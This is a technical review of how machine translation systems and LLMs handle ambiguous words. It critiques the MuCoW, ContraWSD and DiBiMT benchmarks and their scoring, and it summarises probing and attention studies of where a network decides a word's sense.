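One version of MuCoW uses contrastive scoring, as ContraWSD does, and has almost 240,000 sentence pairs in 11 translation directions. The other checks which words appear in the output, as the 2018 suite does, and has 15,600 sentences in nine directions.

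Automatic grouping at this scale introduces errors. Raganato and colleagues checked the grouping by hand for 50 German words. Before the similarity step, the program had given every word at least two senses, but a human annotator found two or more in only 18. With the best settings, the similarity step raised the share of correct groups from 33% to 67%, but lowered the share of true groups that the program found from 48% to 28%.

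The program marks a good translation wrong if it assigns two synonyms to different senses, and it accepts a bad one if a group of translations is too broad. For example, the German words it accepts for "pot" in "Drain the pasta and return the pasta to the pot" include *Kochtopf* (cooking pot), but also *Blumentopf* (flower pot) and *Nachttopf* (chamber pot).

Nobody checks the translations that match neither list, and there are many of them. At WMT 2019 about 85% of the German-to-English translations matched a list, but only 69% of the English-to-German ones and 68% of the English-to-Finnish ones. Raganato and colleagues reported two measures:

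Precision = correct translations / (correct + wrong translations)

Recall = correct translations / all examples

Recall defined this way cannot exceed precision, because "all examples" includes the unmatched ones. Yet one German-to-English system in the published results has a precision of 73.6% and a recall of 83.0%. On the download page for the *MuCoW* data, the Helsinki-NLP team acknowledges that the results tables used a different definition of recall from the one in the papers. The published recall figures are therefore not the share of all sentences that a system got right. The precision figures are unaffected.

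Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *An Evaluation Benchmark for Testing the Word Sense Disambiguation Capabilities*, rebuilt MuCoW with 206,395 test sentences in ten directions and left out film subtitles to make the text more uniform. They also supplied training data, so a researcher who trains a system on that data alone knows exactly how often each sense appeared in it. For instance, 98.1% of the examples for *Krebs* are about cancer and 1.9% are about crabs. This is an advantage over the other tests, whose users have to guess how rare a sense was in a system's training text.

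The 2020 version is less useful for testing the rarest senses, because the program drops any sense with fewer than 20 examples. Most of the words that remain have only two senses. Raganato and colleagues also calculated a weighted precision, which gives partial credit for a wrong sense that is close to the right one. They measured closeness with the same kind of vectors that the program uses to merge senses, so a bad vector can distort both the test and the score.

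Known training data doesn't help in testing systems that other people have already trained, so Scherrer, Raganato and Tiedemann (2020), in *The MUCOW word sense disambiguation test suite at WMT 2020*, reused the 2019 sentences. They found no substantial progress in a year, "at least to the extent that it is measurable by the MUCOW method". That caution was sensible because the lists contain so much noise.

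### DiBiMT and its hand-made lists

DiBiMT is the benchmark that supplied the whiskey and Honolulu sentences. Campolungo, Martelli and colleagues built the 2022 version, with about 600 English sentences and five target languages. Martelli and colleagues enlarged it to 667 sentences and eight languages: Bulgarian, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Russian, Slovene and Spanish. The focus word is a noun in 350 of the sentences and a verb in 317. They made the enlarged version as follows:

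1. They took example sentences from WordNet and Wiktionary, with at most one sentence per sense from each, and linked each focus word to its BabelNet synset.
2. A program drew up two lists for each target language. The good translations were the words in the right synset, and the bad ones were the words in the other synsets of the same English word.
3. The program dropped a sentence if BabelNet gave one of the good translations for another sense of the focus word as well. "Bank" in the sense of an aircraft manoeuvre is *avvitamento* in Italian. The Italian word also has to do with screws, but "bank" does not, so it causes no confusion.
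4. Six annotators checked the sentences and the lists by hand.

The annotators rejected about 30% of the 948 candidate sentences, for example because the sentence left the focus word's meaning unclear or the word was part of an idiom. On average they removed 60% of the translations that BabelNet had suggested as good, and they added two thirds of those on the final lists themselves. This is further reason to doubt MuCoW's lists, which also come from BabelNet, although MuCoW keeps only words that real translators had used.

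The checks did not remove every translation that fits two senses. *Schuss*, for example, was on the good list for the whiskey sentence in 2022.

To score a system, a program reduces the words of each translation to their dictionary forms and compares them with the lists. Some grammatical constructions need special rules. In *Die Karawane legte jeden Tag fast 100 Meilen zurück*, for example, the program has to join *legte* and *zurück* to recognise the verb *zurücklegen* ("to cover a distance"). A translation is GOOD if it matches only the good list and BAD if it matches only the bad list. The program leaves out translations that match neither list and the roughly 1% of all translations that match both.

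### The DiBiMT formulas

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of matched translations that are good:

Accuracy = GOOD / (GOOD + BAD)

Sense Frequency Influence (SFI) gives more weight to rare senses. Let μ be the frequency rank of the correct sense, so that μ = 1 for the word's most frequent sense, and let GOOD_μ and BAD_μ be the numbers of good and bad translations at that rank. Then

SFI = Σ μ × GOOD_μ / Σ μ × (GOOD_μ + BAD_μ)

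where both sums run over all the ranks in the benchmark. Suppose a system translates three items whose correct senses have ranks 1, 2 and 9, and gets only the last one wrong. Its accuracy is 2/3, or 67%. Its SFI is (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 9) = 3/12, or 25%. If it had failed only on the first item, its accuracy would still be 67%, but its SFI would be 11/12, or 92%. An SFI well below the accuracy therefore means that the errors fall mainly on the rarer senses.

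The weights are somewhat arbitrary. A second sense gets a weight of two whether it is nearly as common as the first or a hundred times rarer. Weighting by rank would exactly make up for rarity under the simplest form of Zipf's law, in which a word's ninth sense is one-ninth as common as its first, but real senses follow that law only loosely.

Two further measures describe the errors. For each BAD translation, the program looks up which sense the wrong word belongs to and finds that sense's rank:

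MFS = BAD translations whose chosen sense has rank 1 / all BAD translations

MFS+ = BAD translations whose chosen sense is more frequent than the correct one / all BAD translations

MFS stands for "most frequent sense" and MFS+ for "more frequent sense". The three-item example has one error, on the item with rank 9. If the system chose the first sense, both rates are 100%. If it chose the fourth sense, MFS is 0% and MFS+ is 100%.

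A system can have a high MFS+ without preferring common senses, because when the correct sense is rare, many of the wrong ones are more frequent. The average focus word in DiBiMT has between ten and eleven senses, and the correct one has an average rank of about five. If a word has ten senses and the fifth most frequent is correct, a system that picked one of the nine wrong senses at random would choose a more frequent one 44% of the time and the most frequent one 11% of the time. The measured rates have to be well above these figures to indicate a bias. When the wrong word fits several senses, the program also counts it as the most frequent of them, which raises both rates.

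The 2022 version had a different frequency measure with a similar name, the Sense Frequency Index Influence. It averages the error rates at each rank, so a lower figure is better. In the three-item example, the error rates are 0%, 0% and 100%, which gives 33%. Comparing it directly with the later SFI will mislead a reader about whether a system has improved.

### What the DiBiMT scores leave out

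On average, 38% of the translations in the enlarged version match neither list, so they do not count towards any of these measures. Suppose a system has 50% accuracy and 38% of its translations are unmatched. Then 31% of all its translations are known to be good and 31% are known to be bad. The true share of good translations could be anywhere from 31% to 69%.

The unmatched share also differs between systems, at about 15% for DeepL and Google Translate but 63% for Gemma-2B, a small LLM from 2024. Their accuracy figures are therefore calculated from different sets of sentences, and a system may look better than it is if it fails to produce any recognisable translation of the hard words.

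In 2022, Campolungo, Martelli and colleagues examined 70 unmatched translations for each language to find out why they were unmatched. In nearly half, the system had left the word out, copied it in English or produced something unrelated. These are real failures, but not wrong-sense errors. Most of the rest were unmatched because of faults in the test. Either the program had processed the translation incorrectly or the right entry was missing from a list.

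Annotators later went through unmatched translations from some of the systems and added the missing words to the lists. The average unmatched share fell from 58% to 38%, and average accuracy rose by about 20 points, although the systems had not changed. The figures imply that about nine in ten of Google Translate's newly matched translations were good. The earlier accuracies were therefore much too low, and some of the later ones may be too. A rise in a system's score between the two versions of the benchmark is also not by itself evidence that the system improved.

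The frequency ranks are another weak point. They come from SemCor, an old corpus of general English text, while translation systems are trained on parliamentary debates, websites and other available translations. A sense ranked sixth in SemCor may be the most common one in the training data. This makes SFI, MFS and MFS+ less certain than accuracy, which does not use the ranks.

DiBiMT also contains far more rare senses than ordinary text does, so accuracy on it is not an estimate of how often a system goes wrong in ordinary text. The most frequent sense is correct in only about 11% of the items, while in 27% the correct sense ranks ninth or lower by frequency. Martelli and colleagues tested a program that always chooses the most frequent sense. It was right 61% of the time on a standard collection of WSD tests but only 13% of the time on the DiBiMT sentences, slightly worse than choosing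 at random (15%).

Suppose a system translates the most frequent sense correctly 90% of the time and other senses 40% of the time. It would be right about 70% of the time on text like the standard collection, but about 46% of the time on text like DiBiMT. The oversampling of rare senses in DiBiMT is deliberate and useful, since a random sample of 667 sentences would contain few of them, but the resulting error rate applies only to that mix of senses.

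The test sentences are dictionary examples, which averaged nine words in the 2022 version, and a system translates each one alone. In a longer document, other sentences might make the sense clearer. But WordNet and Wiktionary are public and print these examples next to the words' definitions. An LLM may have been trained on both the examples and the definitions, which could make the right sense easier to find than in a new sentence.

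## How often do Transformer translation systems get rare senses wrong?

Transformer systems usually translate common senses of a word correctly but get rare ones wrong much more often, so their overall error rate depends on how many rare senses a test contains. In 2018, the best system on a test of German nouns chose the wrong sense for about 5% of them. On DiBiMT, a test where the most frequent sense is seldom correct, DeepL chose the wrong sense in about a third of the translations that matched a word list.

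### Recurrent networks in 2017

The earliest figures are for recurrent networks, the standard design before the Transformer. When Rios and colleagues introduced the contrastive test ContraWSD in 2017, they trained two of these networks, each on 2.1 million sentence pairs from Europarl and news commentary. The German-to-English network gave the correct translation the highest probability in 71% of the items, and the German-to-French network in 70%. Human readers got about 96% and 93% right.

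Rios and colleagues also counted how often each sense occurred in the training data. Accuracy fell steeply as the count went down:

| Times the sense occurred in training | German to English | German to French |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 98% | 99% |
| 5,001–10,000 | 96% | 100% |
| 2,001–5,000 | 94% | 74% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 86% | 93% |
| 501–1,000 | 74% | 83% |
| 201–500 | 78% | 84% |
| 101–200 | 61% | 75% |
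| 51–100 | 79% | 52% |
| 21–50 | 41% | 53% |
| 20 or fewer | 31% | 49% |

A German-to-English item has 3.5 altered translations on average, so a network that ranked them at random would pass roughly 22% of the items. The 31% for the rarest senses is not much better. The French figure for these senses is higher partly because German-to-French items have only 2.2 altered translations on average, so random ranking would pass about 31% of them.

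Accuracy does not fall smoothly from group to group, because most groups contain fewer than ten senses and one difficult word can lower a group's score by several points. Over all the senses, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.75 for English and 0.58 for French, where 1 would mean that a more frequent sense always scored higher. The correlations were almost the same (0.77 and 0.58) when Rios and colleagues used a sense's share of the word's occurrences instead of its raw count. These results therefore don't show whether accuracy depends more on how often a sense appears or on how common it is relative to the word's other senses.

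### Transformers against earlier networks

Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) ran ContraWSD on recurrent networks, convolutional networks and Transformers in *Why Self-Attention?*. A convolutional network combines each token with its close neighbours and repeats this over several layers, so information spreads gradually through the sentence. Information from the first token reaches the fifth in four steps in a recurrent network, two in a convolutional network that combines three tokens at a time, and one in a Transformer.

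The Transformers did best, with a lead of 4 to 8 points. But they differed from the other networks in more than self-attention. For example, they also had several layers of attention to the source sentence and extra processing within each layer. After publication, Tang and colleagues gave all three designs these features and trained them again:

| Network | German to English, first test | German to English, retrained | German to French, first test | German to French, retrained |
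|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 84.0% | 88.1% | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| Convolutional | 82.3% | 87.2% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Transformer | 90.3% | 89.1% | 76.7% | 76.8% |

The Transformer's lead over the recurrent network shrank to about one point in both languages. Tang and colleagues took the remaining lead as further support for the Transformer, but a lead that small could come from chance variation between training runs. Most of the original advantage came from the other features, which a recurrent network can have too.

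The shorter paths between words probably don't explain the Transformer's lead either. Tang and colleagues also tested whether the networks could make a German verb agree with a distant subject, a task where short paths should help most. The retrained recurrent network got 96.9% right and the Transformer got 96.6%.

Better training methods and more data explain much of the improvement since 2017. For German to French, Tang and colleagues retrained a recurrent network on about the same 2.1 million sentence pairs as Rios and colleagues, and it scored 76%, compared with 70% in 2017. For German to English, they used 5.9 million pairs, and their recurrent network scored 88%, compared with 71% in 2017.

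Raganato and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2019. Their Transformer scored 86% on ContraWSD and 67% on the contrastive version of MuCoW, the test with automatically built word lists. A six-layer recurrent network scored 78% and 61%. But a deep recurrent system from the University of Edinburgh, trained on much more data, scored slightly higher than the Transformer on both tests.

Neither team reported separate scores for rare senses, so the higher averages do not show whether the new systems had improved on rare senses or mainly on moderately common ones.

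### The WMT tests of 2018 and 2019

In the test suite that Rios and colleagues ran at the WMT conference in 2018, systems produced their own translations of 20 ambiguous German nouns. The team also tested older systems to measure progress. Edinburgh's 2016 neural system translated the nouns correctly 81% of the time, no better than Edinburgh's statistical system from the same year. Its 2017 system reached 86%, and the best 2018 entry, from RWTH Aachen, reached 94%. The share of translations with a wrong sense fell from 16.5% in 2016 to 11.7% in 2017 and 5.2% in 2018.

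Part of this progress came from the available training data, which grew about eightfold in 2018 when the conference added ParaCrawl, the corpus of web text. But one entry trained without ParaCrawl still scored 88%, two points more than Edinburgh's system from the year before, which had comparable data. Deeper networks also seem to have helped, since an entry with a shallow recurrent network scored only 82%.

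Rios and colleagues report that every system in the 2018 test mistranslated rarer senses more often, but they give no figures. The pattern was most extreme in two systems trained without a parallel corpus. These scored 47% and 43%, mostly because they translated each noun the same way regardless of the sentence. One nearly always translated *Preis*, which means price or prize, as "call".

For the 2019 conference, Raganato and colleagues split their MuCoW results by type of text instead of by frequency. They called a sense out-of-domain if more than half of its example sentences came from film subtitles, because they expected most of the submitted systems to be tuned for news. Facebook's system had the highest precision in both directions between German and English. It scored 81% on in-domain senses and 53% on out-of-domain senses from German to English, and 83% and 56% from English to German.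 The gap was smaller in some other directions. For example, the most precise Finnish-to-English system scored 78% and 71%.

A sense that is common in film dialogue may be rare in news and parliamentary debates, so rarity probably explains part of these gaps. But the subtitle sentences are also more colloquial, which could make them harder to translate however common the sense is.

### Transformers with known training data

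The 2020 version of MuCoW gives direct figures for rare senses. Raganato and colleagues trained standard six-layer Transformers in ten translation directions on data in which they had counted the senses. They then grouped the test sentences by how large a share of the source word's training examples had the correct sense. Their measure is the F1-score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

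The table gives the results on a scale of 0 to 100 for three of the directions, with the average of all ten:

| Share of the word's training examples | German to English | English to German | English to French | Average of ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 56 | 47 | 39 | 54 |
| 20–40% | 77 | 71 | 70 | 74 |
| 40–60% | 87 | 85 | 80 | 83 |
| 60–80% | 93 | 85 | 89 | 88 |
| 80–100% | 95 | 94 | 95 | 94 |

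These scores are not the percentage of sentences the systems got right. As in the 2019 results, most recall figures are higher than the precision figures, which the published definition does not allow. The automatic word lists add further errors. But all five groups use the same measure, and the average falls by 40 points from the most common senses to the rarest.

Most words in this test have only two senses. A system that always chose the more common one would score zero on the rarest senses (the top row), so the Transformers must have made some use of the sentence. However, choosing between the two senses at random might score about as well as they did.

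Raganato and colleagues also compared a smaller training set with a larger one. The extra sentences contained none of the ambiguous words, so both sets had the same number of examples of each sense. The larger set still raised the average for the rarest group from 52 to 54. The gain was largest for English to Czech (46 to 54), while the score for English to French fell slightly. Raganato and colleagues suggest that the additional text helps a system build better representations of words in general.

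### Scores on DiBiMT

DiBiMT is harder than the earlier tests, with more senses per word and far more rare ones. Martelli and colleagues ran the enlarged version on 22 systems, of which 12 were dedicated translation systems and 10 were LLMs. The dedicated systems included Google Translate, DeepL and several free models. OPUS is a family of small Transformers, most of them built for a single language pair, while M2M100 covers 100 languages and NLLB-200 about 200. The numbers in brackets are parameters, the values that training adjusts:

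| System | Accuracy | Accuracy weighted toward rare senses (SFI) | Unmatched translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 66% | 55% | 15% |
| NLLB-200 (3.3 billion) | 58% | 48% | 33% |
| Google Translate | 57% | 48% | 16% |
| NLLB-200 (600 million) | 41% | 31% | 37% |
| OPUS, one language pair (74 million) | 36% | 27% | 26% |
| M2M100 (1.2 billion) | 32% | 23% | 32% |
| M2M100 (418 million) | 26% | 19% | 42% |
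| OPUS, multilingual | 20% | 14% | 52% |

Larger models did better within the same family, but not across families. The single-pair OPUS models beat M2M100, which has about sixteen times as many parameters. The multilingual OPUS model has the same design as the single-pair ones and apparently was trained on their combined data, yet its accuracy was 16 points lower.

The one-point difference between NLLB-200 and Google Translate means little, because the two systems have very different shares of unmatched translations. DeepL's translations are known to be good for about 55% of all test sentences, compared with about 47% for Google Translate and 38% for the large NLLB-200 model. The annotators reviewed unmatched translations from DeepL and Google Translate but not from NLLB-200, so some of NLLB-200's unmatched translations may be correct.

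The averages also hide large differences between languages. DeepL scored 82% in German but only 56% in Chinese and 52% in Dutch.

Martelli and colleagues do not say when Google Translate and DeepL produced the translations. They first submitted their article in January 2024, so the translations were probably made in 2023 or earlier, and the scores may not describe either service today. Research on translation has since moved toward LLMs. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025), most entries in WMT's 2025 general translation task were based on LLMs.

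### Rare senses and words with many senses

Martelli and colleagues grouped the DiBiMT sentences by the frequency rank of the correct sense. Averaged over all 22 systems, accuracy was about 35 points lower for senses ranked ninth or below than for the most frequent sense. They also grouped the sentences by how many senses the focus word has. Accuracy was about 23 points lower for words with 14 or more senses than for words with fewer than six.

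The ten most accurate systems, which include DeepL, Google Translate and the three larger NLLB-200 models, lost 17 points on the words with the most senses, while the other twelve lost 27. On rare senses, the two groups' losses differed by only about 5 points.

Martelli and colleagues suggest that the stronger systems separate a word's senses more sharply because they had more training data. A system trained on plenty of examples of each sense can rule out the wrong ones, even when there are many. But rare senses are probably scarce in every system's training data. Given "The ship will call in Honolulu tomorrow", a system may rule out the senses of "call" about names and telephones but still choose the wrong verb, because its training data had too few examples of ships calling at ports. This explanation is plausible, but Martelli and colleagues did not test it, and they could not inspect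 the commercial systems' training data.

The effects of a sense's rarity and a word's number of senses are also hard to separate. Only a word with at least nine senses can have a ninth-ranked sense, so the rarest senses in the test all belong to highly polysemous words. Some of the 35-point drop may come from the number of senses, and some of the 23-point drop from rarity. Separating the effects would require comparing common and rare senses of words with the same number of senses.

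Rarity lowers every system's accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, but that drop is a larger share of a less accurate system's correct translations. In the table's weighted scores, Google Translate falls from 57% to 48% when rare senses count for more, a relative loss of about 15%. The smaller M2M100 model falls from 26% to 19%, a relative loss of about 25%.

### Which senses the systems chose instead

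When the 22 systems chose a wrong sense, it was more common than the correct one in 76% of errors and was the word's most common sense in 51%. If the errors were random, these figures would be about 44% and 11% for a typical DiBiMT word. The counting method inflates the measured rates somewhat, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference.

The more accurate systems made fewer errors, but their errors favored frequent senses almost as strongly. DeepL and Google Translate each chose the word's most frequent sense in about 51% of their errors, and a sense more frequent than the correct one in about 76%. For the multilingual OPUS model, the least accurate system, the figures were 57% and 82%.

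The systems translated nouns and verbs with almost the same average accuracy, 48% and 49%, which is surprising because the verbs in the test have more senses (11.3 on average, against 9.9 for nouns) and their correct sense is usually rarer. But 45% of the verb translations were unmatched, compared with 33% of the noun translations. If most of the unmatched translations are failures, the systems did worse on verbs. When the systems got a noun wrong, they chose its most frequent sense 55% of the time, compared with 45% for verbs. Martelli and colleagues attribute this difference to verbs having more senses, which gives a system a larger number of common senses to choose from.

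### Why Dutch scores worst

Dutch had the lowest average accuracy of the eight target languages, at 39%. Russian had the highest, at 57%, and German averaged 53%. Ten of the twelve dedicated systems also scored lowest on Dutch. Martelli and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because Dutch has plenty of parallel text, and they offer no explanation.

The detailed results show that the problem in Dutch is mainly with verbs. The systems averaged 42% on Dutch nouns, better than the 39% on Bulgarian nouns. On Dutch verbs they averaged only 34%, ten points below Bulgarian, the next lowest language.

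The word lists may partly explain the low Dutch scores. Before the annotators reviewed the unmatched translations, Dutch averaged 32% and ranked fourth of the eight languages, just ahead of German at 31%. The review raised the German average by 22 points but the Dutch average by only 7. Even afterwards, 40% of the Dutch translations matched neither list, compared with 32% of the German ones. If the Dutch lists still lack many good verbs, nearly all systems would score lower in Dutch, as they did here. Someone would have to check the unmatched Dutch translations by hand to find out whether the systems really choose the wrong sense more often in Dutch.

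## Where in the network is the sense decided?

An encoder-decoder system seems to tell word senses apart mostly in the encoder, before it writes any of the translation. By then, the vector for an ambiguous word usually contains most of the information about its sense.

### One vector for all the senses

The first vector for each token comes from a lookup table, so "bank" starts with the same vector in "central bank" and "river bank", as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out. Older models gave each word a single fixed vector, which was roughly an average of vectors for its senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs:

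v ≈ p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Here p₁ is the share of the word's uses that have the first sense, and v₁ is a hypothetical vector for that sense alone. In the MuCoW training data, German *Krebs* nearly always means cancer rather than crab, so the average would be almost identical to the vector for cancer. The formula comes from a mathematical model of those older vectors, and a Transformer's input vectors need not follow it exactly. If they come close, the surrounding words have to change the vector for *Krebs* a great deal for it to represent the crab, but hardly at all for it to represent the disease.

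### Reading a sense out of a vector

Researchers can't tell a word's sense by looking at several hundred numbers, so they train a probe. This is a small classifier that takes vectors from a finished network and predicts something about the word, such as its sense. The network stays frozen, so training changes only the probe. A typical probe computes

scores = W₂ f(W₁v)

where v is the frozen vector, W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers that training adjusts, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the probe predicts the right sense in new sentences, v probably contains information about the sense.

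Marvin and Koehn (2018), in *Exploring Word Sense Disambiguation Abilities of Neural Machine Translation Systems*, trained English-to-French recurrent systems with one, two, three and four encoder layers. They hand-labelled the senses of "right", "like", "last" and "case" in 426 sentences, then took the vectors for these words from each system's last encoder layer. Measures of how tightly the vectors clustered by sense showed no trend with depth, although they had hoped deeper encoders would separate the senses better. A probe averaged 76% with one layer, 88% with two, 85% with three and 74% with four.

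Marvin and Koehn suggested that encoders might not capture enough of the sentence, though they called their results preliminary. Their test was too small to show whether this is so. "Last" had the same sense in 91 of the 97 sentences where its sense was clear, so a probe that ignored the vectors and always chose that sense could have scored about 94%. The senses of "right" were more evenly split, and the probe's scores ranged from 44% to 63%, but with about 15 test sentences, that is a difference of only three sentences. The four systems were also trained separately, so comparing them doesn't show how a vector changes from layer to layer within one system.

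### The encoder against the decoder

Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the experiment with far more data. They trained six-layer systems from German to English and French and took ambiguous nouns from ContraWSD. Their probe received the vector for a noun together with the vector for a possible translation, and had to answer whether the two matched. For *Schlange* in a sentence about people waiting, it should answer yes to "queue" and no to "snake". It had about 41,000 training examples for English and 33,000 for French. These are its scores for the Transformers:

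| Vector given to the probe | German to English | German to French |
|---|---|---|
| Input vector of the noun | 63.2% | 68.9% |
| Last encoder layer | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Last decoder layer | 98.3% | 96.9% |

The input vector contains nothing about the sentence, so a probe that uses it can at best learn each noun's usual translation. The encoder raises the probe's score by 34 points for English and 27 for French, while the decoder adds little more than one point. Most of the encoder's gain comes in the first layer, and the score keeps rising with each layer after that.

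The first published version reported decoder scores of 91.2% and 91.6%, lower than the encoder scores. Tang and colleagues traced this to a programming error and corrected it in *Erratum to Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*. Even the corrected scores may overstate what the decoder contributes in normal use. To get the decoder's vectors, the researchers forced each system to produce the human translation, so when it reached the noun, it already had the earlier words of a correct translation, such as "waited in the", which can contain clues to the sense.

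The encoder scores may also be too high. Each German sentence supplied about seven yes-or-no examples, and Tang and colleagues picked the test examples at random. They do not mention keeping examples from the same sentence together. If those examples were split up, nearly every test sentence also appeared in the probe's training data with other candidate translations. The probe could then have memorised that a particular encoder vector for *Schlange* went with "line" and accepted "queue" for the same vector. It could not have done this with the input vector, which is the same in every sentence. The encoder almost certainly adds information about the sense, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

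### Where attention falls

A year earlier, in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, the same team (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2018) had studied cross-attention, the step in which the decoder uses the encoder's vectors. They expected the decoder to give more weight to context words when it translated an ambiguous noun, because those words help identify the noun's sense.

Tang and colleagues had an eight-layer German-to-English Transformer translate ContraWSD sentences and measured how much attention weight it gave each source word as it wrote the translation. Each layer had eight attention heads, which calculate separate sets of weights in parallel. The researchers took the highest weight from the eight heads in each layer, then averaged over the layers.

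Contrary to what the researchers expected, the average weight on the word being translated was higher for ambiguous nouns (0.74) than for all nouns (0.69) or all words (0.57). The system also translated ambiguous nouns more accurately when more of the weight fell on them. This would make sense if the encoder has already put the clues into the noun's vector. The decoder doesn't need to attend to the German word for "waiting" if the vector for *Schlange* already reflects it.

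Taking the highest of eight weights hides what the other heads do, some of which probably attend to context. In one example, the system had to translate *Stelle* as "job" rather than "place". In the fifth decoder layer, the weight fell mainly on *Stelle* itself. By the eighth layer, some weight also fell on *garantiert* ("guarantees") and *Leuten* ("people"), which help to identify the sense. The decoder may therefore do a little disambiguation of its own, which would fit the extra point it gained in the probe experiment.

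In their 2019 paper, Tang and colleagues found a different pattern in self-attention, which links the source words inside the encoder. In the first layer, 87% of the ambiguous nouns gave their largest weight to themselves in the German-to-English system, and 90% in the German-to-French one. From the second layer on, much more of the weight went to other words. Ambiguous nouns also kept less weight for themselves than nouns in general. To measure how widely a noun spread its attention, they used entropy:

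E = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

where aᵢ is the weight on word i. Entropy is zero if all the weight is on one word and highest if every word gets the same weight. From the second layer on, it was lower for ambiguous nouns than for nouns in general, so these nouns drew on fewer words.

The two papers are compatible, because the encoder can gather clues from the context and the decoder can then read them from the noun's representation. The evidence on self-attention only compares averages, though, and the small set of ambiguous nouns in ContraWSD may differ from other nouns in ways unrelated to ambiguity.

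### Does a better encoder mean better translations?

The German nouns in these experiments had only 2.4 senses on average. Martelli and colleagues used the much harder DiBiMT sentences to probe the encoders of ten free translation systems. They trained each probe to choose the sense of an English word, with SemCor and sense-labelled text from WordNet as training data, and removed any sentences that were also in DiBiMT. They then compared each probe's accuracy with the accuracy of the complete system's translations, counting only the sentences whose translations matched a word list. Six of the systems are shown here:

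| System | Probe on the encoder | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (3.3 billion) | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| NLLB-200 (600 million) | 39.1% | 40.6% |
| M2M100 (1.2 billion) | 33.3% | 31.8% |
| M2M100 (418 million) | 27.4% | 25.8% |
| OPUS, one language pair | 25.9% | 36.0% |
| OPUS, multilingual | 10.0% | 20.1% |

Across all ten systems, the correlation between the two scores was 0.95. Martelli and colleagues conclude that the decoder uses the encoder's vectors to disambiguate. This is very likely, since the decoder has no other access to the source sentence. But the correlation alone doesn't show that poor encoder vectors cause the translation errors, because a system with more training data will probably have both a better encoder and a better decoder. A more convincing test would check whether a system mistranslates "call" in the same sentences where the probe picks the wrong sense.

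For the two M2M100 models, the probe scored about 1.5 points higher than the translations. Martelli and colleagues write that this "could indicate" that the decoder doesn't always use all the information it receives. The evidence is weak, because the gap is small and the two scores measure different things. The probe picks a sense from a list, while the system has to write a word that appears on another list.

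The OPUS models have a gap of about ten points in the other direction. Martelli and colleagues suggest that their decoders make up for the encoders' weak vectors, for example by using more capacity for a single target language. The probes may also have missed information that the decoders could use, because the OPUS vectors are shorter and their probes therefore smaller. A system can also sometimes translate a word correctly without identifying its sense, as with German *Schuss*.

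### Translation encoders against BERT

Martelli and colleagues also trained a probe on BERT, the encoder that learned from untranslated text, and tested it on all the DiBiMT sentences. The probe chose the right sense 46.7% of the time. Only the two best NLLB-200 encoders scored higher, at 53.3% and 48.8%. A third NLLB-200 encoder scored 45.9%, and the other seven translation encoders scored between 12.5% and 39.7%.

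The likely reason is that BERT was trained to fill in hidden words from their context, and detailed information about how words are used helps with that task. Separating senses that share a translation is less useful to a translation encoder. The comparison is slightly unfair to translation encoders, because the probe tests for English dictionary senses that translation may not require. On a standard collection of WSD tests, where common senses are correct more often, BERT scored 79.5% and nine of the ten translation encoders scored between 73.9% and 80.6%.

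The vectors from an untrained BERT with random parameters contain almost nothing about meaning. A probe trained on them still scored 57.1% on the standard tests, not far below the score from always choosing the most frequent sense, but only 12.3% on DiBiMT. A probe can therefore score well on ordinary text just by learning which senses are common, so its score is evidence about the network only to the extent that it exceeds the score of a control like this.

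### What a probe can prove

A probe that clearly beats such a control proves that the vectors contain information about the sense, but not that the network uses it. Tang and colleagues cautioned in the original version of their 2019 paper, as the erratum records, that their probe tested only whether a classifier could extract the information. A decoder has a harder task, because it must choose a word from its entire vocabulary rather than accept or reject one candidate.

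A low score is harder to interpret, especially for rare senses, because the probe needs labelled examples too, and SemCor has few examples of rare senses. If a probe misses the sense of "call" that means stopping at a port, the encoder may have failed to separate that sense from the others, or the probe may have been trained on too few examples of it. The DiBiMT experiments therefore can't show how many rare-sense errors start in the encoder and how many arise later.

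A more direct test is to change a vector and see whether the output changes. One way is activation patching, in which researchers copy a vector from one run of a model into another run and let the model continue. Recent experiments of this kind have mostly used LLMs.

### Inside large language models

In a decoder-only LLM, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the vector for "bank" therefore can't contain any information about the river, even in the last layer. Only the vectors from "river" onward can combine information from both words. The LLM can still use the clue when it translates, because it processes the whole source sentence before it starts writing. But a researcher who looks only at the vector for "bank" may miss the clue.

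Several studies found that senses separate most clearly before the last layers. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of the 32 in Llama-2, whereas in encoders later layers are usually more informative. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) used a second network to break an LLM's vectors into simpler features, which distinguished a word's meanings better from around the sixth layer.

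*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared pairs of sentences in three LLMs with between 117 million and 32 billion parameters. The vectors for an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, but the models' next-word predictions differed most in the final layers. This suggests that the distance between vectors can understate how well a model separates two senses, which is another reason to be cautious about the clusters that Marvin and Koehn measured.

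Scott and colleagues also used activation patching and concluded that the late-layer vectors determine the output, but their evidence about senses is less clear than that conclusion suggests. One of their example pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The text is identical up to "bank", so a decoder-only model gives "bank" the same vector in both, and swapping those vectors would change nothing. Swapping the vectors for "money" and "fishing" could change the prediction, but neither is the ambiguous word. The experiment also didn't involve translation.

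Only a few neurons in each layer seem to respond strongly to the difference between senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) reports that they make up less than 1% of every layer in the 12-layer models tested. A probe that used these selective neurons identified the sense more than 90% of the time, while one that used neurons with little or no selectivity did about as well as chance.

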